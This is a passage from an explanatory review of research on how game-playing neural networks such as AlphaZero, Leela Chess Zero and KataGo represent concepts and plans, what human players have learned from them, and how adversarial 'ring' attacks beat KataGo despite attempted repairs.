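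| Term | Meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko | Repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Force | Require an immediate response | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Probes predicted Go terms significantly better than they predicted 60 ordinary control words, and better from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy. Words that were easy to predict from one trained network were usually easy to predict from the other, even though the two were trained differently.

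The low score for "eye" may reflect the comments rather than the networks' representations, since reviewers often leave obvious things unsaid and may mention things that never happened in the game. When Tomlin and colleagues instead used simple rules to identify eyes, walls, cuts and ladders on the board, the average scores were 0.96 and 0.98. The comments can also make a probe look better than it is. The control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most of the Go terms, presumably because reviewers tend to use it in certain kinds of position. A good score for a Go term may likewise reflect the situations in which people use it rather than the concept itself.

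The rule-based patterns were easiest to read from early layers and the words from later ones. This suggests that later layers carry more abstract information, of the kind people put into comments, but the study did not test whether either network used this information to choose moves.

### Search before representation in Hex

In the board game Hex, two players take turns filling cells with stones, and each tries to build a chain between two opposite sides of the board. A bridge is a useful pattern of two stones of the same colour with two empty cells between them, each touching both stones. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can fill the other, so the stones are effectively connected.

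Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied nine such concepts in an AlphaZero-style program on a 9-by-9 board. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way. This preserves the information on each board but separates neighbouring cells, so the patterns no longer mean anything in the game. They subtracted the probe's accuracy on these boards from its accuracy on real ones.

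They also tested whether the program could use each concept. For a bridge, they built positions in which the opponent had just filled one of the two cells and the program would lose unless it filled the other. By the end of training, the program could win the test positions for all the concepts that help to connect stones.

With its tree search, the program began to pass the tests of play about halfway through training, before the probes' accuracy began to improve. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search found the concepts first and the network then learned them. This is plausible because training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search prefers. However, the researchers did not change the representations to see whether play changed, and a linear probe would miss a concept that the network already represented in a more complicated way.

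Concepts that could win the game at once were easiest to read from the last layers, and those that would matter only later in the game from the middle layers. The program was worse at avoiding dead cells, which cannot affect the result whichever colour fills them. At the end of training, it still played in them in 25% of the tests. A wasted move does not change the result of a game that is already decided, so training did little to discourage such moves. A concept can therefore be correct and useful to people without being important to how the network plays.

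### A follow-up move inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero. The version they studied is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It has a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads copy information between squares. The researchers turned off the program's search, so any planning had to happen inside the network.

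The experiments used chess puzzles with a single winning move. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network plans ahead, information about the later rook move should affect its choice of the knight move.

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and removed those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since these might not need planning, and those that Leela itself got wrong. That left about 22,500. For each puzzle they made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then patched activations from the changed position into the original one, for one square and one layer at a time.

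The measure was the log odds of the correct move, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that Leela gives it. In layer 10, overwriting the square where the follow-up move would land, such as h4, lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. That would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the most damaging of 61 other squares in each puzzle, and the average reduction was only 0.55. (The comparison left out the square of the first move and the one they had altered, both of which obviously matter.)

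One attention head in layer 12 often copied information from the follow-up's square to the square of the first move. When Jenner and colleagues set the number that controls this connection to zero, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero had a much smaller effect.

Other heads have connections that follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If the follow-up was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from its landing square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles that continued beyond the follow-up. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. Such specific damage is hard to explain unless the network computes what the rook would do on its new square.

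A probe identified the square of the follow-up move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. The difference shows that the probe's accuracy depended partly on what the network had learned in training. The interventions strengthen this evidence because they show that the activations that predict the follow-up also affect the first move.

The result applies to unusual positions. Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles for which looking ahead was likely to help, and kept only those that Leela solved. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, in 83% of these puzzles, compared with 47% before the selection. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues don't know what algorithm produces the follow-up, or why the square of the opponent's reply matters so much less.

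### Longer lines and plans that lose

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to longer puzzles. If each player's moves are counted separately, the follow-up is the third move of the line. He found that the fifth move also affected the choice of the first in most kinds of puzzle. A probe predicted the seventh move poorly, though better than on a random network, so the seventh move may be close to the limit of how far the network looks ahead.

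Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with two roughly equal solutions. Disrupting the square of one solution's follow-up move often made Leela more likely to choose the other solution, which suggests that the network considers more than one line of play. But the strength of these effects depended on factors such as whether the opponent's reply was a capture and whether the line ended in checkmate. Cruz concedes that he cannot tell whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. A network that had learned many common sacrifices together with their follow-ups might produce similar results.

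A network can compute a correct plan and still play a different move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines "forgotten" puzzles, in which Leela's middle layers favour the right move but its final output does not. The study repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles to find out whether the look-ahead fails, or works normally but is then overridden. It concludes that learned preferences override the look-ahead. If so, a researcher could find the winning line in the activations and still be wrong to predict that Leela will play it.

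### Readable plans in Sokoban

Researchers have come closer to describing the complete algorithm a network uses in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back. Sokoban has no opponent, so a plan is a single route for each box. The networks studied are recurrent, meaning they process a position several times and carry activations over from one pass to the next.

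In 2025, Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions mapped the network's planned route. When the researchers changed the activations to mark a different route, the network tended to follow it. The plans emerged in training around when the network began to benefit from extra passes before it moved, as one would expect if it used those passes to plan.

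Also in 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues traced part of the algorithm in the weights of a similar network. Some channels each represent one direction of movement. If the "push right" channel is active at a square, the network plans to push a box right from there. That push would move the box one square to the right, so the weights copy the activation to that square, which extends the route. Other weights extend routes backwards from the targets until the forward and backward routes meet. When a route runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace it.

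This explains how the network makes plans, whereas the studies of Leela mostly show that Leela has plans. The explanation is partial, and was probably easier to find because Sokoban has few rules and the network's channels line up with the squares of the board.

### Dividing up an evaluation

Go has no such simple plan to read out. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tried to divide KataGo's value estimate into contributions from groups of stones. Write *v*(*T*) for the estimate when only the stones in *T* are present out of those under study. The interaction of a group *S* is

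*I*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) *v*(*T*), summed over every subset *T* of *S*

where |*S*| is the number of stones in *S*. For two stones, this is the value with both, minus the value with each alone, plus the value with neither. Suppose these values are 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 and 0. The interaction is then 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.4, which means that the stones are worth 0.4 more together than they are separately.

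A player could use an interaction's value to see which stones work together, which is the kind of reason people have given for AlphaGo's shoulder hit. However, the interactions add up to the total for any network, even one with random weights, so the decomposition is informative only if a few interactions account for most of the value. The computation also grows quickly, since 20 stones have more than a million subsets. Removing stones can create positions that rarely occur in games, and the network's estimates for them may be unreliable. A large interaction also doesn't explain how the network calculated the value of the stones it identifies as mattering together.

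Poupart (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that distinguish good chess plans from bad ones. He compared activations from a better and a worse continuation of the same position, and trained the autoencoder to separate the features they share from those that differ. This bears more directly on why a program preferred one move to another. But he judged the features mostly by inspecting examples, which is weaker evidence than the interventions on Leela.

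### From concepts to one superhuman move

There is now good evidence that a game-playing network's calculations have something in common with human thinking about the game. Researchers can find familiar concepts in networks that never trained on human games. In some chess puzzles, they can also identify a planned later move and show that it affects the choice of the current move.

None of these studies fully explains a single superhuman move. The best evidence of planning comes from puzzles with a known solution, where a chess player could explain the winning move without looking inside the network. The position in which AlphaGo played move 37 had no known solution, and the move's value depended on the average of thousands of evaluations.

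Most of the experiments also leave out the search, which AlphaZero needs to play at a superhuman level. To explain move 37, researchers would have to identify what raised the value network's estimates in the positions that followed it, trace how the network calculated those estimates, and show that the same reasons account for the difference between this shoulder hit and the next-best move.

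## What people have learned from game-playing networks

Players can learn from a program without a full explanation of any of its moves. What they learn also tests a partial explanation, because someone who understands an idea should be able to use it in new positions. The experiments with feature visualisations used a similar test, in which people tried to predict a neuron's response to new images.

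### Searching AlphaZero for unfamiliar ideas

The probes that McGrath and colleagues trained could find only chess concepts that people already had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, first released in 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people might lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

They treated a concept as a direction in one layer's activations and used AlphaZero's search to find candidates. From a given position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rates lower. Write *z*⁺ₜ for the layer's activations after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z*⁻ₜ for the activations after *t* moves of a rejected one. The method looks for a list of weights *v* that solves

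minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … + |*v*ₙ|, subject to *v*·*z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ₜ for every *t*

The concept must therefore be at least as strong at each step of the preferred line as at the same step of the rejected one. Minimising the absolute values favours directions that involve few neurons. A list of zeros would satisfy the formula as written, so the method also needs a way to exclude it, such as a minimum gap. If a plan works by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses. The researchers also added inequalities from rejected lines that branch off later, and ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between them might be arbitrary.

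Schut and colleagues took positions from AlphaZero's own games in which two late versions of the network, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. The layers they searched have 16,384 activations each, far more than the inequalities a single position provides, so many directions will satisfy the inequalities by chance, and many will mean nothing outside the position they came from. The researchers therefore used two filters.

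The teachability filter used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. For each candidate concept, the researchers collected other positions that satisfied its inequalities, and chose a student whose top move matched the final network's in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student to imitate the final network on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Students learned the remaining concepts faster from the selected positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. They also improved more on random test positions, so part of the benefit may come from the selected positions being good training material in general.

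To filter concepts for novelty, Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. In one layer, the activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, while those from human games spanned 7,857. They kept a concept only if they could always reconstruct it more accurately from the main directions in AlphaZero's games than from the same number of directions in human games. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. The concepts that passed are less typical of human games, at least as AlphaZero's network represents them, but a grandmaster might still know these ideas and seldom have a reason to use them.

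### Teaching four grandmasters

The four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

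| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Second | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Third | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Fourth | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) at first and 24 of 51 (47%) later. Almost half of this gain came from the player who had initially solved none. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

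The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Even if the changes were as similar as these counts allow (five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one, three zeros and two losses of one), the standard error would be about 0.32. The gain might still be statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

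A more serious limitation is that the paper describes no control group for the grandmasters. The researchers concede that the lessons may have primed the players to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves, though they think top players are less susceptible to this because they routinely search for such moves. A second group could have studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions before taking the same final test, and the student networks did have a comparison of this kind. Without one for the grandmasters, it is unclear whether they learned the particular concepts or became better at guessing what AlphaZero would play.

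In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn advance, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn advance weakens the position of Black's king. In the line AlphaZero predicted, White later gives up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. This sacrifice leaves White better only if the pawn has advanced; otherwise White is losing.

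People can follow this explanation of a single plan, but the concept is supposed to cover other positions too. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero's plan involved a quiet queen move and a later pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, which would fit much of strong chess. They admit that it may not be clear what the examples have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of 4 puzzles beforehand and 2 of 4 afterward, so they may have learned something from the examples that nobody has managed to put into words.

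### Better moves in professional Go

Go players have been learning from game-playing networks for much longer, though not in a designed experiment. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used KataGo to evaluate 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They scored each move as 100% minus the difference between the chance of winning after KataGo's preferred move and the chance after the human's move. For example, if the chance was 55% after KataGo's move and 52% after the human's, the human's move would score 97%.

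The scores changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other superhuman programs. Players also left known sequences of moves earlier in the game. With adjustments for player and stage of the game, scores for the first move in each game to depart from all earlier games rose by 1.11 percentage points, while scores for all other moves rose by 0.60 points. Those first departures scored 0.61 points lower than other moves before 2016, but only 0.09 points lower afterwards.

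The review *Computers and chess masters* (2024) reports similar timing in a study by Choi and colleagues. Move quality was fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning appeared in early 2017, then improved by about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more. The review also describes a natural experiment by Shin's group, in which players in the Korean Army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This comparison is better evidence than the dates alone that the programs caused the improvement, although military service could have affected the players' training in other ways.

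### Copying or understanding

Players could have improved by memorising the programs' openings. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) points out that agreement between human moves and those of a program like AlphaGo Zero has risen steeply since 2017, and suggests that people copy the program's solutions and pass them on.

Shin and colleagues tested whether memorisation could explain all of the improvement. About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games had left all previously recorded sequences by move 21. Players also responded better immediately after an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred moves, when a memorised sequence would no longer apply. The researchers then treated 600,000 moves from games between programs as if they had been played before 2016, so that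 human moves repeating them no longer counted as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

These results make it unlikely that players only copied whole openings, but they are weaker evidence against copying shorter sequences. Go has many standard local sequences, called *joseki*, which players can use in one corner regardless of the rest of the board. A board position can therefore be new as a whole even if part of it is copied from a program. A player may also copy a program's second choice, which would count as a different move. The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game, where copying is easiest.

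Over a longer period, the change in openings looks modest. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games played between people from 1600 to 2024, focusing on the first two moves. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace soon returned to its earlier level. No new families of openings appeared, whereas players in the early 20th century had created many.

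The two studies are compatible. Beheim's measure compares each year with the one before, so a low value means openings have settled, not that players have returned to their old ones. Players can also keep the same first two moves and improve the moves that follow. Beheim sees people and programs converging, since programs trained without human games also arrived at many human openings. People had less to unlearn than some expected after AlphaGo's surprising moves, such as move 37.

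Neither study collected players' explanations of why their moves were good. A player can try a move at home, see the program's estimate fall, and avoid that move in a tournament without knowing what is wrong with it. Repeating this over thousands of positions could improve a player's judgement in new ones, and the results suggest it did. But the reasons players give one another would still be their own and might not match anything the network computes.

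### A ring of stones

By 2022, professionals had been studying with superhuman Go programs for about five years. That year, Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that one such program, KataGo, has a weakness that amateurs can exploit once they know about it. They found it by training an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network to predict its moves but could not read its weights. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

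Their first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, ending the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a second attacker. This one gets KataGo to build a connected group of stones in a closed ring around some of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring, and KataGo does not defend the group until it is too late to prevent the capture.

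This attacker won all 1,048 games against the version of KataGo with the new rule and no search. It still won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo made 4,096 visits per move, which the researchers estimate makes KataGo much stronger than any person. Against the original version, it won 72% of games even when KataGo made 10 million visits per move. More search therefore helps but does not fully correct the network's misjudgement.

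The attacker loses to amateur Go players and beats KataGo only by steering the game into positions that KataGo handles badly. The same strategy worked against other superhuman programs. Human experts learned to use it without a computer's help and consistently beat several of these programs.

Ordinary games show how a program plays in positions that arise between strong players. Rings of this kind are presumably rare in those positions, and when KataGo plays itself, both sides misjudge them in the same way. Two programs could choose the same move in every recorded game and still differ completely in how they handle a ring. The professional games that Shin and colleagues studied could not have revealed the problem either, because KataGo was used to evaluate the moves. A human move that exploited KataGo's misjudgement of a ring would have counted as a mistake, though such moves are probably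 too rare to affect the averages.

The experts who repeated the attack nevertheless learned to predict a serious mistake by KataGo in new games well enough to cause it, without needing to know anything about its hidden layers. A network's behaviour can therefore reveal a weakness if someone produces the right positions, which here required an opponent trained to produce them.

### Repairs that did not last

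Beginners can learn to protect a ring, and KataGo's developers tried to teach KataGo to do the same. From December 2022, they started a small share of its training games from positions containing such rings, and the new versions defended well against the original attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against the repaired versions. They also tried their own repair, with nine rounds of training KataGo to beat the latest attacker and then training the attacker to beat the new KataGo.

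| Version of KataGo | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | From the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Newly trained | 512 | 81% |

All these attackers used rings that differed in size, position or the stones inside. People find the variations about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn to counter each more or less separately. After nine rounds it beat all the earlier attackers but still often lost to new ones. The repairs did make attacks harder, particularly when KataGo searched for longer.

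Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that did not involve rings. An attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones when a rule against repeating positions prevented it from capturing one back. The mistake is odd because one of the network's inputs marks the moves that this rule forbids.

The attacks alone do not explain why KataGo misjudges rings. One possible cause was its convolutional design, in which each filter covers only a small part of the board. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a vision transformer to play Go at a professional level, but ring attacks beat it too. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that faces only copies of itself may settle on a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails on rings.

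They also conclude that the networks do not represent rings as a feature. Lost games cannot establish this, because a network would lose in the same way if an early layer represented the ring but later layers did not use it. Telling these explanations apart would require probes and interventions on the activations, as in the studies of Leela.
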